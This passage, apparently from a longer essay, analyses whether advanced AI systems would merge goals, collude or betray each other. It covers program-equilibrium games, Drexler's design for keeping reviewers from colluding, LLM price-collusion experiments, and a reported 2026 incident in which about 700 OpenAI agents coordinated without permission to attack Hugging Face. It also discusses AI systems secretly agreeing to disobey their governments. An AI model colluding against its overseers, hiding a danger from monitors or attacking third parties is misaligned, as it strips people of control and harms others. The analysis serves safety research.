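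Two rival systems can both gain a lot by merging instead of fighting. Suppose they contest resources worth 100. A fight would destroy 40, and the stronger system has a 75 percent chance of winning the other 60. On average, fighting would give the stronger system 45 and the weaker one 15, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives the stronger system between 45 and 85. Governments often face similar choices but cannot be sure that the other side will keep an agreement. After a merger, only one system remains, and the agreement is built into its goals.

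The two systems would still have to choose the weights, and a weighted average of their goals can leave one system with nothing it wants. Suppose one system wants telescopes and the other wants gardens, each values every additional one as much as the last, and the merged system gives both goals the same weight. If a telescope takes slightly fewer resources than a garden, the merged system will build only telescopes. Two systems that did not know which took fewer resources might accept equal weights as a fair gamble. If they did know, the one that wanted gardens would insist on something else, such as a fixed share of the resources.

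Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree to all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. Such agreements might leave two groups rather than a singleton, because the last two would have no third party to trust.

### A game with readable programs

Cooperation between separate systems may depend on whether each can verify what the other will do. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, shows why. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate with or betray the other without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

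| | B cooperates | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A betrays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by betraying and only 3 by cooperating. If B betrays, A gets 1 by betraying and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by betraying in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies a version of the game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. A can submit a program that cooperates only if B's program will cooperate. If B does the same, both get 3. If B switches to a program that betrays, A's program detects this and betrays as well, so B gets 1 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so game theorists call this a program equilibrium.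 Mutual betrayal remains possible, because a player who expects the other's program to always betray cannot do better than to betray as well.

Imperfect inspection can be enough to deter betrayal. Suppose it catches a disguised betrayer with probability q. The betrayer gets 1 if caught and 5 if not, which averages 5 − 4q. Honest cooperation brings 3, so it is at least as good if q is 50 percent or more. But if successful betrayal would bring control of the world, worth 100 instead of 5, the betrayer's average rises to 100 − 99q. Inspection then has to catch about 98 percent of betrayers for cooperation to be as good.

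Players who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without inspection, because each can punish a betrayal later. The threat of punishment does not prevent a betrayal that gives one side a decisive advantage, since the victim can no longer punish anyone. Superintelligent systems could therefore cooperate for years and still need very reliable inspection once one of them could defeat the rest.

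Reading another program's code has also proved difficult in practice. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the early theoretical programs depended on exact matches between the two players' code, so two programs that worked the same way but named their variables differently would have betrayed each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which any program could read its opponent's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the highest-ranked programs ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

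Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. But these were short programs in a common programming language, while an AI system's goals lie somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. A system that learned to read those numbers would find it much easier to make binding agreements with other systems.

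### What could divide them

Copies of an AI system can have different aims even when their goals are worded identically. If two copies both have the goal of keeping "this computer" running, each aims to protect a different computer, so they cannot work together without reservation. They could do so if their shared goal were to make Norway richer. Wu argues that the parts of an AI system will never betray it, because their interests are identical to those of the whole. This argument holds only if the parts' goals do not refer to the parts themselves.

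Systems might also fail to act as one because they were trained differently and serve different people or organizations. A system that has learned to serve a Chinese company and one that has learned to serve the American air force may have little in common, and each may have trouble predicting the other. They could still gain from a deal, since even opponents usually prefer some outcomes to a destructive fight. But they would need more proof of each other's intentions than two copies of the same system would.

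Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose two systems could fight over resources worth 100, the fight would destroy 20, and each system believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning. Each expects 60 from fighting and will accept no less in a deal, but 100 is not enough to give both 60. They would agree if they could show each other their real strength. However, doing so may expose a system's weaknesses, which the other could attack instead of making a deal. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work showing that systems can partly overcome this problem by disclosing information only if the other side commits to cooperate.

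These divisions make unity less certain, but temporary ones would not help governments much. Two systems might join forces against their governments and then fight each other. By then the governments would have lost control, and the war could do them further harm.

### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler thinks that developers can keep AI systems from acting as one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that even superintelligent systems need not collude, and that people can therefore get safe answers from systems they do not trust individually. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

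Collusion is easiest when the systems are few and similar, can talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It also helps if the plot can survive a few defectors and if all the systems know their situation. Drexler proposes reversing these conditions. A government that wanted a missile defence plan could ask several different systems for competing proposals and have others look for faults in them. Each system would answer one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, and would receive only the information it needed.

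*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* extends this design to large projects. AI systems compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents then carry out the plan step by step, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people. No single system runs the whole project. Drexler thinks organisations would want much of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

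For example, suppose twenty systems review a plan that contains a hidden danger. A reviewer earns 10 for reporting it. If all twenty keep quiet, the plan succeeds and each gains 30, but if any of them reports the danger, the plan fails and those who kept quiet gain nothing. The expected gain from keeping quiet is 30 times the chance that the other nineteen also keep quiet, so a reviewer does better by reporting unless that chance is above one in three. If the reviewers decide independently, each of the others would have to be more than about 94 percent likely to keep quiet for silence to be the better choice.

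Reviewers that know little about one another should therefore report the plot. But if all twenty confidently expect the others to stay silent, each does best by staying silent too, and the plot succeeds. Drexler's safeguards are meant to keep reviewers from becoming that confident.

Critics reply that superintelligent systems could still become confident that the others would collude. Each might work out how the others reason, see that all of them would gain by keeping quiet, and do so without exchanging a message. These critics think it is naive to expect systems much cleverer than people to miss an outcome that is better for all of them. Drexler answers that nobody has given an explicit argument for the very strong claim that collusion is "inevitable". He needs only one workable arrangement of systems, so critics can't refute him by describing a different arrangement that would fail.

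Other objections are more practical. Twenty copies of one model would probably all keep quiet or all report. Systems that work over the internet are hard to isolate, and language models learn from much the same text, so they know a lot about each other. Drexler accepts that people should often count several copies as one source of information. He adds that copies cannot coordinate on anything new if they cannot exchange information, and that testers can rerun a saved copy many times with slightly different questions to catch it in a lie.

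Drexler is right that builders can make collusion harder, and his opponents have not shown that it is inevitable. But his design may be slow, because systems that could not share discoveries freely would speed up research less than the cooperating systems in the earlier research-speed example. A government in a close race would be tempted to let its systems talk to each other, remember everything and manage whole projects. The design also does nothing about builders who ignore it. Drexler acknowledges this, and wants people to use trustworthy AI advice to build defences against the systems that careless or malicious people create.

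### Experiments with present-day systems

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether different language models collude less than copies of one model. Four models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek ran competing firms in a simulated market. Each model was its company's cheapest, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. In every period, each firm set a price and then saw the others' prices. The instructions told the models to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The firms could not communicate.

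Lee tried 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. Profits were measured on a scale from 0 (ordinary competition) to 100 (a perfect monopoly).

| Four firms in the market | Average score |
|---|---|
| All Claude | 79 |
| All Gemini | 72 |
| All DeepSeek | 24 |
| All GPT | −15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33 |
| One of each | 2 |

Mixing models did not reliably prevent high prices. The mixed markets averaged 31 and the uniform ones 40, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude scored higher than markets with either model alone. Among the mixtures where GPT firms did not make up half the market, the one with a single firm of each model scored lowest. That result fits Drexler's argument better, though the evidence for the effect weakens after correction for the number of mixtures tested.

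Copies agreed with each other easily, but not always to their benefit. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every firm kept its opening price of 3.00, although the most profitable price for a monopoly was about 2.05. So many customers stopped buying that each firm earned less than half what it would have earned under ordinary competition. The models generated notes describing this as stable cooperation. Prices in the GPT markets also mostly drifted too high, which gave those markets a negative score.

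Firms could also profit by undercutting the others. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek firms tended to earn the most, partly because they charged slightly less. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude firms cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. They seem to have been leaving prices alone out of habit more than enforcing an agreement. A more capable rival would probably have exploited that habit much further.

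*Institutional AI* (2026) tested AI models in two-firm markets, using three pairs of identical models and three pairs of models from different companies. According to Lee, matched and mixed pairs colluded to about the same degree. Instructing the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. This suggests that a government should not rely on orders alone, but that supervision can work while the supervisor is stronger than the systems.

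Language models' behaviour also depends heavily on how researchers describe the game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to maximise their combined payoff when their instructions covered several rounds and explained that one player's gain was not always another's loss. But *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better betrayed each other more readily in games played only once. If that trend continued, more capable systems would need stronger commitments to stay united, though they might also be better at making them.

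Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their payoff without deceiving anyone, others to deceive when it helped, and others only to maximise their payoff. They repeated each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting each time. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents and exploited the honest programs only moderately.

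The researchers then calculated which kind would spread if successful players multiplied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of either honest players or deceivers could last. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers replaced both. Which group wins therefore depends on the game, even when all the players are copies of one model with different instructions.

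An incident in 2026 provides evidence from outside these simple games. OpenAI's agents coordinated among themselves, without permission, to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact and about 700 of them joined the attack.

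The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend, but it is weak evidence about how superintelligent systems would behave. One company ran all the agents on the same test, so they had similar tasks and did not serve rival governments. They also had far less to gain by betraying one another than systems deciding whether to share control of the world would have. Outside investigators could reconstruct much of what happened, whereas superintelligent systems might hide their cooperation or cooperate without communicating. Greater ability could make such systems more likely to cooperate or more likely to betray one another.

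The attack is also consistent with Drexler's argument, because its agents resembled one another and communicated freely over several days, which is close to the arrangement he warns against. But it shows that a developer can create those conditions unintentionally.

### Checks, balances and bargains

Testing each system separately would miss some of this behaviour. In Lee's markets, all-Gemini and all-Claude groups scored 72 and 79, but a mixture scored 92, which those two scores would not have predicted. Two GPT firms were also enough to keep most markets from settling on stable prices, even when the other two firms used a model that usually settled. Developers therefore have to test groups as well as individual systems. Four models can fill a four-firm market in 35 ways, of which Lee tested 11, and twenty models can fill it in 8,855 ways. Nobody can test every combination, so developers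 would also have to limit which systems can interact.

Wu argues that humanity would be safer with several competing superintelligent systems than with one, because a system might protect people to stop a rival from gaining by their destruction. This could work if the systems remained rivals and people were useful to at least one of them. But rivals can also make agreements at the expense of others. In 1884 and 1885, European governments competing for colonies met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part.

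Hanson has suggested relying on law instead. In a passage that *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes, he compares people living among far more capable machines to pensioners choosing a country to retire in, who would mostly need its inhabitants to respect their property. If the machines used the same law with people as among themselves, breaking it to rob people would also endanger the machines' own property.

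In the same post, Dai replies that systems able to merge their goals would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson's proposal is therefore most promising if the systems stay divided, and offers little protection once they merge.

Which of the four cases holds also determines who can keep a promise. If the leader's systems are loyal, a treaty with its government at least binds the party that controls them. Superintelligent systems might also ease the commitment problem between states. Two governments could build a joint system to enforce their agreement, watch each other while building it, and hand over their weapons in small steps so that neither was ever defenceless. This adapts Dai's merger to states, but it would require both governments to be able to check the new system's goals.

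If the systems had secretly agreed to disobey, a government could sign a treaty it had no power to carry out. A rival would have to bargain with the systems themselves, and threats against American cities might not influence systems that did not care about Americans. If the agreement included systems in other countries, every government would lack the power to carry out its treaties. People could still bargain if they controlled something the systems needed, such as power stations or chip factories, but they would lose that leverage as the systems learned to run those themselves.

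A government could try to prevent such a pact by keeping the ability to shut down or alter its systems. Dai points out in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that a system people can change in this way seems unable to merge with one they cannot. A foreign system would give up its independence to a partner whose government might later change the terms. This control is therefore a useful safeguard but also a competitive handicap, because systems not subject to it could merge and outcompete those that are.
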